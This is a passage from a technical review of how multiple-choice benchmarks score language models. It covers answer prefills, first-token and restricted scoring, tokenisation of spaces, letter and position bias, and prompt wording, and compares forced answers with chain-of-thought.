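| Model | Accuracy when valid, plain | Accuracy when valid, prefill | Newly valid answers, estimated accuracy |
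|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 83 | 90 | 92 |
| Ministral-8B | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none valid | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemma-7B | none valid | 62 | 62 |
| Zephyr-7B | 58 | 59 | 60 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 78 | 66 | 56 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 72 | 68 | 40 |

With the prefill, Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy on questions with a valid answer fell from 78 to 66 per cent, but this doesn't show that the prefill made the model choose worse. The prefill more than doubled the number of these questions, so the two figures cover different sets. If the model tends to open with a letter on easy questions when there is no prefill, the set without the prefill was easier. Comparing the same questions with and without the prefill would settle this, but that requires results for individual questions.

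On these estimates, more valid answers meant more correct ones on MMLU, since every figure in the last column is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. About nine in ten of Phi-4-14B's newly valid answers were right, compared with four in ten for Qwen-2-7B.

The same division explains why the prefill lowered two models' full-vocabulary accuracy on Social IQa. Ministral-8B's accuracy among valid answers rose from 76 to 79 per cent, and Mistral-Nemo-12B's stayed at about 79. Both models scored lower only because they began their replies with an answer label less often.

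### Why the restricted score needs another explanation

The restricted score compares only the probabilities of the label tokens, so higher validity can't raise it directly. If a prefill made each of the four letters a thousand times more probable, the validity rate could go from 0 to 100 per cent, but the same letter would still be the most probable of the four on every question, and the restricted score would not change. Something close to this happened with Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

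The restricted score can rise only if the prefill changes which letter ranks first on some questions. Gemma-2-9B's restricted score on MMLU rose by 38.2 points, so on at least 38.2 per cent of the questions a wrong letter ranked first without the prefill and the right one ranked first with it. This is probably partly because "A" can be an article at the start of a reply.

A simple formula connects the two scores. On a question with a valid answer, the most probable token is also the most probable label, so both methods record the same answer. On the other questions, full-vocabulary accuracy gives no credit, but the restricted score still credits the model if the correct label is ahead of the other labels. Let $R$ be the restricted score and $b$ the share of these other questions on which the correct label is ahead. Then

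$$R = F + (1-v)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F \;\le\; R \;\le\; F + (1-v)$$

The bound follows because $b$ lies between 0 and 1. It holds only if both measures use the same text and the same label tokens.

Solving for $b$ shows how well the model ranked the letters when it was about to write something else. In the plain set-up on MMLU, $b$ was about 63 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 46 per cent for Gemma-7B and 34 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Llama-3.1-8B already ranked the letters fairly well, so the large rise in validity did little for its restricted score. Gemma-2-9B's ranking was not much better than guessing.

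The bound also shows that the mismatch between the two sets of published figures goes beyond Qwen-2-7B's result on SciQ. With the prefill, Llama-3.1-8B's restricted score on MMLU should be between 64.0 and 64.7, but Cappelletti and colleagues report 68.4. Its restricted score is also too high on the other three benchmarks in the full-vocabulary analysis. On OpenBookQA, for example, it should be at most 81.0 but is 84.8. Ministral-8B's score on OpenBookQA is 1.2 points too high. All 32 scores without a prefill satisfy the bound, as do 26 of the 32 with one.

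The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, though the handling of spaces and line breaks could be the cause here too. Until someone identifies the cause, the estimates of $b$ are approximate, and a gap of a few points between the two kinds of score may have nothing to do with the model.

### Valid every time and right half the time

A model can rank the labels wrongly even when it has most of the information it needs. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them wrong. The model answered YES every time, so all of its answers were valid but only 50 per cent were correct.

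The model's logits were much more informative than its answers. The margin between the YES and NO logits, $m(x) = L(\text{YES};x) - L(\text{NO};x)$, was usually higher for conclusions that followed than for those that did not, with an AUC of 0.887. But the margin was above zero on all 1,200 trials, so the model answered YES every time.

Villuri and colleagues corrected most of this by replacing the rule "answer YES if $m(x) > 0$" with "answer YES if $m(x) > \tau$". They chose $\tau$ using 29 of the 30 logical structures in the test, scored the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0 to 81.0 per cent. Putting four solved examples in the prompt gave 81.4 per cent, mainly by centring the margins on zero.

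The researchers did not test a prefill, but it could plausibly work in a similar way by removing a general preference for one letter. A restricted score could then rise a lot without the model judging the options any better. However, the correction may depend on the real questions, because accuracy reached only 55.9 per cent when the researchers estimated the model's preference from prompts with meaningless placeholders.

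Qwen3-8B had the opposite problem on the same task. Its answers were usually correct, but it sometimes didn't give one. When it replied freely, 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, and its accuracy was 84.8 per cent. Of the other replies, 93.7 per cent were correct. Forcing a choice between the two words raised accuracy to 94.3 per cent, so nearly all of the extra valid answers were correct.

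### Probability that goes to other wordings

Before lettered options became the usual format, many evaluators compared the probabilities of whole answers. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argued that this underestimates models, because a correct idea can have several wordings that split the probability. In their example, the correct answer "whirlpool bath" can score lower than "puddle" because the phrase is rare and much of the probability goes to "bathtub", which is not an option.

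To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided each answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a phrase such as "? the answer is:". A rare answer phrase also has a low probability in the denominator, so its rarity no longer lowers its score. For the largest GPT-3, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 61.0 to 66.7 per cent on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent on ARC-Easy.

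Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether getting more probability onto the listed options generally raises accuracy, as these gains might suggest. They tested six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and part of MMLU. Three were base models (OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3, curie and davinci), and three had received further training (FLAN-T5, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003). Each prompt contained the question alone, the question with the options in a sentence, or the question with lettered options, along with zero to eight solved examples.

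Option mass, the total probability a model gives to the answer options, was close to 100 per cent for all six models when the prompt included lettered options and one solved example. But higher option mass did not always come with higher accuracy. Curie and OPT 30B were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which is also when their option mass was lowest. The rank correlation between option mass and accuracy was negative for these two models on every benchmark, and as low as −0.91. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, it was between 0.86 and 1.00. The other two models had positive correlations on two benchmarks and negative ones on CommonsenseQA.

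Another of their tests shows more directly that a model can give a valid answer without being able to pick the correct one. Without solved examples, showing models the MMLU options but not the question raised average option mass from 0 to 67 per cent, but accuracy by only about six points. Adding the question then raised option mass by only three more points, but accuracy by about 12.

These results apply only partly to prefilling. Wiegreffe and colleagues raised option mass by changing the prompt, and the base models may have done worse because they had trouble matching letters to options. A prefill leaves the question and options unchanged. The strong positive correlations also came from models with further training, which are closer to the ones evaluators now prefill. Even so, a rise in option mass does not by itself show that a prefill has improved the model's choice of answer.

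### Errors that a valid label leaves in place

Getting more valid answers can fix gating errors, in which the model doesn't open with a permitted answer, but not binding errors, in which it ranks a wrong answer first. Karim and colleagues' recall tasks suggest that fixing gating errors can improve accuracy very little.

In one of these tasks, the prompt assigns a word to each of two keys, with filler text in between, and asks for the first word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's most probable token was the right word on 10.7 per cent of prompts. Gating errors made up 35 per cent of its mistakes, but choosing the most probable word from the roughly 50 candidates raised accuracy only to 15.8 per cent. A prefill that made every answer valid without changing the order of the candidates would therefore still have left the model wrong on 84.2 per cent of prompts.

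By the formula for $b$, only about 16 per cent of the gating errors hid a right answer, compared with 63 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. (The figures are slightly rough. In two of Karim and colleagues' eight comparisons, accuracy over the candidates is lower than accuracy over the whole vocabulary, which their definitions rule out.)

Binding errors needed a different remedy. When the researchers repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400 on prompts with 1,024 tokens of filler, so the model could evidently do the task when the information was nearby. But repetition failed for a Llama model on a harder task with 2,048 tokens of filler, because the model no longer began its reply with a candidate answer. That prompt already ended with a cue for an answer, so such a cue does not guarantee even a valid answer.

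These are artificial memory tasks, and the proportions of the two errors may be very different in an exam. The tasks still show why an evaluator should count both kinds of error before expecting a prefill to help.

### How a choice becomes a letter

Choosing an option and producing its letter seem to be separate steps inside a model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied these steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their prompts listed four options and ended with "Answer: (". They trained linear probes on ARC-Easy questions to identify the option the model would choose from its internal state at various points in the prompt.

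The probes could already detect the winner just after the last option, before the model reached "Answer". To find out whether they were detecting an option or a letter, the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the winning text but not its new letter. Near the end of "Answer: (", the reverse was true.

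To test whether the models use this information, Wong and colleagues also took the part of the internal state that the probes had picked out and copied it from one run of the model into another. Copying it just after the options or at "Answer" had almost no effect on the answer, but copying it at the final bracket had a strong effect. The models seem to choose an option first and convert it to a letter only when the letter comes next. *MIB* (2025) proposes a similar process, in which the model finds the answer's position and then looks up its label.

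This fits the idea that a prefill recovers a choice the model has already made. A cue such as "my answer is: " comes after the options and gives the model a place to convert its choice into a letter. But the evidence is indirect, because Wong and colleagues tested only two small models and did not compare prompts with and without the cue.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar division between parts of Olmo 7B Instruct. The attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another, made one letter more probable than the rest. The multilayer perceptrons, which process each position separately, made all the letters more probable together, which mainly affects whether the model answers with a letter rather than another word.

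That would explain how validity can change so much while the choice stays the same. In the same study, the chosen letter received nearly all of the probability when the prompt included three solved examples, but accuracy was similar without them.

Models also have to learn to match letters to options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with an easy task, in which the prompt states an object's colour and the model must choose the letter for that colour. They gave the task to versions of the Olmo 7B base model saved at different points in training. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100 per cent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some of the versions that could match letters to options in this task still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

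A model that can solve a problem may still match its answer to the wrong letter. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, Qwen3-4B did well when the answers were YES and NO. But when it had to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. It separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. In such a case, every answer could be valid and nearly all of them wrong, and changing the threshold wouldn't help.

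Even when the text asks for a letter, the letter a model gives may not reflect all its knowledge. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) tested this in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* by training a probe to predict the correct option from the model's state at the end of the answer cue. The table shows how many percentage points the probe's accuracy was above or below the model's own.

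| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| GSM8k (mathematics) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (bias), age questions | +9.3 | +29.3 |

On most of MMLU, the probe recovered almost no correct answers that the model had missed. An evaluator who already places a suitable cue before the scored position therefore has little accuracy left to gain there, at least by this method. On TruthfulQA, the models gave the wrong letter on many questions that the probe got right, and getting more valid letters would not correct those errors.

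But the probes may overstate the models' knowledge. Park and colleagues trained them on correct answers from the same kind of test, so they could have learned which sort of option tends to be right. On BBQ, "undetermined" is the correct answer to about half of the questions. On the study's two sets of BBQ questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose it only 13 to 27 per cent of the time, while the probes chose it 38 to 51 per cent.

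## How far wording, spacing and labels move the score

The evaluator chooses the wording of a prefill, and if different wording would clearly change the score, the score depends on that choice as well as on the model. In the published tests, rewording a prefill changes most scores by a point or less. A misplaced space, or which letter labels the correct answer, can have a larger effect.

### Ten wordings of the same prefill

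Cappelletti and colleagues repeated their comparison with ten prefills, including the default. The shortest was "I choose: ", and the longest was a full sentence about the "context and underlying assumptions" of the question. For each model and benchmark, they report the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over the ten prefills.

On MMLU the spread was between 0.2 and 0.9 points for all eight models, and on SciQ it never exceeded 0.7. Moral Stories was the least stable benchmark, with spreads from 2.8 to 9.0 points. Some models also had large spreads on MC-TACO and HellaSwag, such as 5.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B on MC-TACO and 6.0 for Qwen-2-7B on HellaSwag.

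The average gains over the plain set-up mostly remain after the change of wording. The right-hand column below, calculated from the published means, covers the six models whose figures look sound.

| Model | Average gain, default wording | Average gain, mean of ten wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.0 | 2.4 |
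| Qwen-2-7B | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Some results on single benchmarks depend on the wording of the prefill. On MC-TACO, Phi-4-14B scored 82.5 without a prefill and 86.1 with the default one, but it averaged 81.2 over the ten wordings. Testing only the default would make prefilling look helpful on this benchmark, although on average it slightly lowered the score.

Guo and colleagues also found that wording mattered little in their forecasting test. Replacing "Out of 100 such readers, about " with "Number: " changed the average AUC of three Qwen3 models from 0.6156 to 0.6145.

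All ten wordings end in a colon and a space, so the spread in their scores doesn't show how the ending affects accuracy.

### An apparent mix-up in the published scores

Some of the figures for Phi-4-14B and Zephyr-7B cannot be right as printed.

| Benchmark | Phi-4, default | Phi-4, mean of ten | Zephyr, default | Zephyr, mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 73.4 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 73.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 87.8 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 87.8 |
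| LogiQA | 34.6 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 33.1 |

The default is one of the ten wordings, which limits how far it can lie from their mean. Suppose one of $n$ scores differs from the mean by $d$. The other deviations must then add up to $-d$, and their squares have the smallest possible sum when each equals $-d/(n-1)$. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, then

$$n\sigma^2 \;\ge\; d^2 + \frac{d^2}{n-1} = \frac{n\,d^2}{n-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |d| \le \sigma\sqrt{n-1}$$

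In a set of ten scores, none can be more than three standard deviations from the set's mean. Phi-4's default score on RACE is 13.8 points below a mean with a standard deviation of 0.27 points, which puts it about 51 standard deviations away.

Zephyr's figures show the reverse pattern, and each model's default score nearly equals the other's mean. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two models' entries in some rows. The means are probably correct, because they give Phi-4 the higher scores and it is much stronger than Zephyr on MMLU. The default and plain scores would then be swapped. If this inference from the numbers is right, Phi-4's average gain from the default prefill is 7.9 points instead of 7.3, and Zephyr's is 2.8 instead of 3.4.

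Swapping the entries back would also remove one of Cappelletti and colleagues' two examples of a default that was not the best choice. They report that Phi-4 scored 5.8 points higher on LogiQA with the average wording than with the default. After the swap, the default would score 40.6 and the average 40.4. Their other example, Gemma-7B's gain of about six points on Moral Stories, is unaffected.

Two more entries exceed the three-deviation limit by smaller margins, and no obvious swap explains them. Llama-3.1-8B's default score on ARC-Easy is 2.0 points from a mean with a spread of 0.39, and Qwen-2-7B's on LogiQA is 2.4 points from a mean with a spread of 0.62.

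### Picking the best wording

Cappelletti and colleagues chose their default after preliminary trials. Such a choice can inflate a score even when nobody intends it to.

Imagine ten wordings that are equally good and differ only by luck on the particular questions in the test. The highest of the ten scores will still be above average. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum is

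$$E[\max] \approx \mu + 1.54\,\sigma$$

Mistral-Nemo-12B has a spread of 0.74 points on MMLU, so picking the best wording would add about 1.1 points to its score. On Moral Stories, its spread is 9.0 points, and picking the best wording would add almost 14. Any part of the gain that came from luck would disappear on new questions. Some of it may last because the wording suits the model better, but a comparison with a second model is then fair only if that model's wording was chosen through the same search.

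Using one default for every model and benchmark leaves much less room for this. Among the 106 model-benchmark pairs left after excluding six that look swapped, the default scores above the mean of the ten wordings in 64, below it in 35 and equal to it in seven. On average, it scores 0.4 points higher. That difference is a small part of Gemma-2-9B's gain, but it is not negligible for a model that gains only two points.

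An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the wording before seeing any scores, or by choosing it on questions that are not in the test. Averaging over several wordings also works. It takes more runs but shows how much the wording matters.

The choice of prompt can have a large effect on rankings, judging by a study of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six such models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first when the others had to use their worst prompts. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) compared five prompting methods on six chat models and also found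 that the choice of method could materially change leaderboards.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) recommends the opposite, which is to optimise the prompt separately for each model before comparing them. Companies tune prompts for the model they use, so a shared prompt may favour a model they would not pick after tuning. This argument is good when the aim is to choose a model for an application, though the tuning still requires questions separate from those in the test. Tuning is poorly suited to measuring knowledge with a prefill, because the score then also depends on how hard someone searched for a good prompt.

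### Where the space goes

People write "Answer: D" with a space after the colon. An evaluator can put that space at the end of the prompt and score the letter "D", or end the prompt at the colon and score a space and letter together. The finished text looks identical, but the tokens differ. These are the two versions for Llama 3.1:

| Prompt ends with | Last tokens of the prompt | What the evaluator scores | Its number in the vocabulary |
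|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: " | "Answer", ":", " " | "D" | 35 |
| "Answer:" | "Answer", ":" | " D" | 423 |

It is reasonable to score the letter either with or without a leading space. In the list of options, each letter starts a line with no space before it, so the bare "D" is the same token that labels the option. But when software tokenises the whole string "Answer: D", it joins the space to the letter. The model has therefore presumably seen the joined version far more often in training, and a separate space followed by a bare letter is unusual.

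Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared joining the space to the answer letter with keeping the two separate, across 15 models and six benchmarks. On MMLU, joining them raised every model's accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 points, and 13 of the 15 gains were statistically significant. The largest difference on any benchmark, 11.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag, was far from typical.

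Moving the space before the answer letter changed which model led on MMLU. When the space was part of the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 82.3 per cent and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 81.9. When the space was joined to the letter, Qwen led by 83.2 to 82.6.

Calibration improved for 12 of the 15 models. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 7.4 to 1.7 points for Gemma 3 4B but rose from 3.9 to 4.9 for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

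Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also varied the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage remained with five solved examples, with other option orders and in five other languages, reaching 4.3 points in Chinese. It shrank to half a point and was no longer significant when the model reasoned before answering. With numbers as labels there was no difference, because Llama keeps the space and the digit as separate tokens either way.

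They recommend joining the space to the answer letter and comparing models only on scores measured that way. This also applies to prefills, because they placed "Answer:" after the marker that opens the reply when testing instruction-tuned models. Joining the space to the letter raised the MMLU scores of the four models labelled as instruction-tuned by 0.3 to 1.5 points. All ten of Cappelletti and colleagues' prefills end in a space, so their scores might rise a little if the space were joined to the letter instead, but nobody has published that comparison.

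### Missing spaces and shared first tokens

The recommended version, with a space before the letter, does not suit every chat template. Many templates end with a line break, and a letter at the start of a line normally has no space before it. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 240 reading questions with the answer letter at the start of a line. The median total probability of the option letters was below $10^{-11}$ with the space and about 1 without it. The highest-scoring option was still the same in both versions for 96 per cent of questions, and accuracy was 69.6 per cent with the space and 72.1 per cent without it.

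Some chat templates instead end after a word or marker, with neither a space nor a line break, so the model has to supply the gap itself. This happened with Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B in the forecasting test, where the permitted answers were numbers. Falcon's most probable token was a space on 35 of the 64 questions and a line break on the other 29. After Guo and colleagues added a space to the end of the prompt, the most probable token was the start of a permitted number on 63 questions. Mistral's most probable token had been an answer letter on 30 questions, which made it look as though the model was often answering the quoted exam question. Adding the space reduced the number of those questions to one.

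Adding the missing space to the options can make them indistinguishable to a first-token score, which is worse than the original problem. G-Eval, a method for having a model rate summaries from 1 to 5, uses a prompt that ends in "Coherence:". Adding a space before each number raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from 0.00001 to 0.994. But the model's vocabulary treats that space as a separate token, so all five options then began with the same token. The first-token score gave every summary the same rating on all seven models.

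Whether answer options share a first token depends on the model's vocabulary. Five numbers, each written with a leading space, had different first tokens in GPT-2 and three Flan models. The options " yes" and " no" had different first tokens in all 11 models that Guo and colleagues checked, but " (A)" and " (B)" shared theirs in every one.

The safest approach is to tokenise the finished prompt together with each option and see which token comes next. Tokenising the options on their own can mislead. For Mistral, it gave an option mass of 0.45, which was the probability of a space, when the true figure was about 0.000004. If a prompt ends in a space and adding an option changes how the prompt itself splits into tokens, the space is probably in the wrong place.

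### Preferences for letters and positions

Even when the wording and spacing are right, a model may favour one letter regardless of which option it labels. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by moving every correct answer in MMLU to the same letter. The move changed the models' accuracy, which would have stayed the same if they had judged only the content.

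| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B's score ranges over 27 points, and different models are biased toward different letters. The bias could come from the letter itself or from its place in the list. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters so that, for instance, B might label the last option, and this barely changed the imbalance. Removing the letters and having the models choose among the option texts usually reduced it a lot. They concluded that most of the bias came from the letter tokens and that position had a smaller, less regular effect.

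Dropping the letters lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA when the prompt had no solved examples. It makes more sense for models that don't reliably follow instructions, which is why *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) scores option texts. Another remedy, telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should be fair to all of them, didn't help.

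Zheng and colleagues' own correction, PriDe, estimates the preference from a few questions and divides it out. It treats the observed probability of a letter $d$ as a product:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(d)\times P_{\text{debiased}}(o_d)$$

$o_d$ is the option that the letter labels. Reordering the options changes $o_d$ but, by assumption, not the prior, so averaging over several orders gives an estimate of the prior. Correcting for a prior estimated from 5 per cent of the questions raised average MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points, while running every question in four orders raised it by 4.9 points.

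The bias has shrunk since 2023 but hasn't gone away. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving test on newer models that answered directly, without reasoning. The gap between the best and worst letter was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. They conclude that larger models are more robust. The first and last models in that list fit this conclusion, but Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both had wider gaps than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

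Higher accuracy does limit the damage. Ok and colleagues point out that a question whose chosen option changes with the order must get at least one wrong answer. If $K$ is the number of options and $A$ the accuracy averaged over all rotations, then

$$\text{flip rate} \le \min\bigl(1,\; K(1-A)\bigr)$$

If a model averages 95 per cent accuracy across all four rotations of the answer options, its choice can change on at most 20 per cent of questions. Its accuracy can't differ between any two rotations by more than the share of questions on which its choice changes.

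When correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, gains on some letters offset losses on others. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), some models avoided option D, yet scores from a single run were very close to the average over four placements of the correct answer. So on a balanced test, letter bias may change many individual answers but have little effect on the overall score.

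In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) gave models 26 variations of each five-option medical question, with options reordered, removed or replaced by "none of the above". They counted a question as correct only if the model got every variation right. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least 10 points. MedLlama3's fell by more than 50 points, though its ordinary accuracy was close to GPT-4o's. Part of each drop comes from the stricter scoring rather than order bias, because getting 26 answers right is harder than getting one right.

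### Whether a prefill reduces letter bias

"A" gets extra probability at the start of a reply because it is also an English article, and a prefill should remove most of at least this one source of bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have indirect evidence that ordinary word use affects which labels models choose. When they used both "A" and "I" as labels in survey questions, small models favoured "I", which also often begins a sentence. When they used letters that are about equally common in English, the models' preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but their preference for particular positions grew.

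Other evidence suggests that much of the bias would remain. Zheng and colleagues, like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, found strong preferences when they read their open models' probabilities directly after "Answer:". A prefill puts a chat model in much the same situation. The position of an option can also matter without letters. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), an AI judge of images still favoured the first image when arbitrary codes replaced the letters.

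No study seems to have tested directly whether prefilling changes letter or position bias. Cappelletti and colleagues varied the wording but not the order of the options, and Ok and colleagues varied the order but did not compare results with and without a prefill. An evaluator could test this by running the same model on every rotation of each question's options, with and without a prefill, and comparing the flip rates and each letter's share of the answers. This takes eight runs per four-option question.

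## What an immediate answer measures in a model that can reason first

A prefill such as "my answer is: " prevents a model from reasoning in writing before it answers. This hardly matters for a question about a capital city, but when a question needs three lines of algebra, the letter may be little better than a guess, even if the model could solve the problem in a paragraph. Whether the prefilled score is too low depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Letting the model reason first also distorts the score, because the model can reason about the answer options as well as the problem itself.

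### Why writing helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It passes the text through a fixed number of layers in order, and each layer can use only what the earlier ones produced. If the model has $L$ layers, an immediate answer depends on a chain of at most $L$ steps, however hard the question is. When the model writes a token, that token joins the input and the next pass starts again at the first layer. After $n$ tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain is

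$$(n+1)\,L$$

A model with 32 layers that writes 100 tokens of working before its answer takes 3,232 sequential steps instead of 32. The useful gain is smaller, since many of those tokens are ordinary connecting words. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a measure based on this idea, the length of the longest path through the computation that avoids any point people can read, such as a written token.

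Prefilled words don't lengthen the model's chain of reasoning, because the evaluator chose them in advance and they can't record an intermediate result such as 7 × 8 = 56. They do give the model extra positions at which to compute in parallel, which might help a little, but MMLU scores barely changed across the short and long prefills that Cappelletti and colleagues tried.

### MathQA and ARC-Challenge

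With Llama-3.1-70B as the classifier, freely written answers clearly beat prefilled ones on only two benchmarks, MathQA and ARC-Challenge. These are the restricted first-token scores:

| Model | MathQA, plain | MathQA, prefill | ARC-Challenge, plain | ARC-Challenge, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 25.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 60.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 29.8 | 36.5 | 48.0 | 56.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.8 | 34.0 | 52.4 | 60.8 |
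| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.0 | 33.8 | 52.7 | 60.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 23.5 | 25.4 | 51.3 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.1 | 25.1 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.1 | 24.5 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 23.3 | 24.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 |

MathQA questions have five options, so guessing gives about 20 per cent accuracy. Four of the models stay within six points of that even with the prefill. Phi-4-14B gains 20 points, so scoring its first token without the prefill considerably understated what it could do, but it still gets more than half of the questions wrong.

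Cappelletti and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks require more advanced reasoning, which a prefill cannot replace. This is convincing for MathQA, despite the mixed results with xFinder, but less clear for ARC-Challenge. Molfese and colleagues, who also used a short prefill, found written answers only 1.6 points ahead there, so something other than missing reasoning may lower these ARC-Challenge scores. Validity rates would help settle this, but the paper gives none for either benchmark.

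### The same models with and without working

*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of written reasoning on 36 models. Each model answered the same questions in three ways. With chain-of-thought, the prompt asked it to think step by step. In the "requested" condition, the prompt asked for the final answer alone. In the "forced" condition, the evaluator prefilled the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

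The most accurate model was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. The table shows how many percentage points chain-of-thought added to its accuracy.

| Benchmark | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 1.4 | 6.1 |

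The two columns differ because models often reason when told not to. In the requested condition, Qwen4-Max gave answers longer than 16 tokens to 79 per cent of the MATH-500 questions. A judge model checked 80 of Qwen4-Max's long answers from across the tests and found a reasoning step in every one.

A short calculation connects the columns. Let $C$, $B$ and $F$ be accuracy with chain-of-thought, with requested answers and with forced answers, and let $w$ be the share of requested answers that are long. Suppose long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Then

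$$B \approx wC + (1-w)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C - B \approx (1-w)(C-F)$$

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. The assumption is only roughly true. Across 29 smaller open models, long requested answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0 per cent of the time, compared with 46.9 per cent for chain-of-thought and 17.7 per cent for forced answers on the same questions.

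An instruction to give only the answer isn't equivalent to a prefill if the model can write freely. In 18 to 21 per cent of model pairs, depending on the benchmark, switching between the two methods changed which model gained more from reasoning. The reversals on BIG-Bench Hard remained when Ariel and colleagues limited the forced answers to the permitted options, a method similar to a restricted first-token score.

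Forced accuracy, measured with the reply prefilled, was at least stable, staying between 22.8 and 25.1 per cent under six wordings of the request. Requested accuracy rose and fell with the amount of reasoning each wording allowed. Solved examples also affected how much the model reasoned, and five of them cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent. They lowered requested accuracy by 5.67 points on average but raised forced accuracy by 2.87.

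These tests mostly required numbers or short phrases. Answering at once probably lowers accuracy less in multiple choice, judging by *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six ways of turning reasoning on or off, including a prefill, in six models. Strict demands for the answer alone cut accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points, averaged over the five models whose thinking mode could be fully disabled. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. That fits the small gaps between prefilled and written answers on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Redux, since extra reasoning helps less when a question mainly requires recall.

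### Switching reasoning off with an empty thinking block

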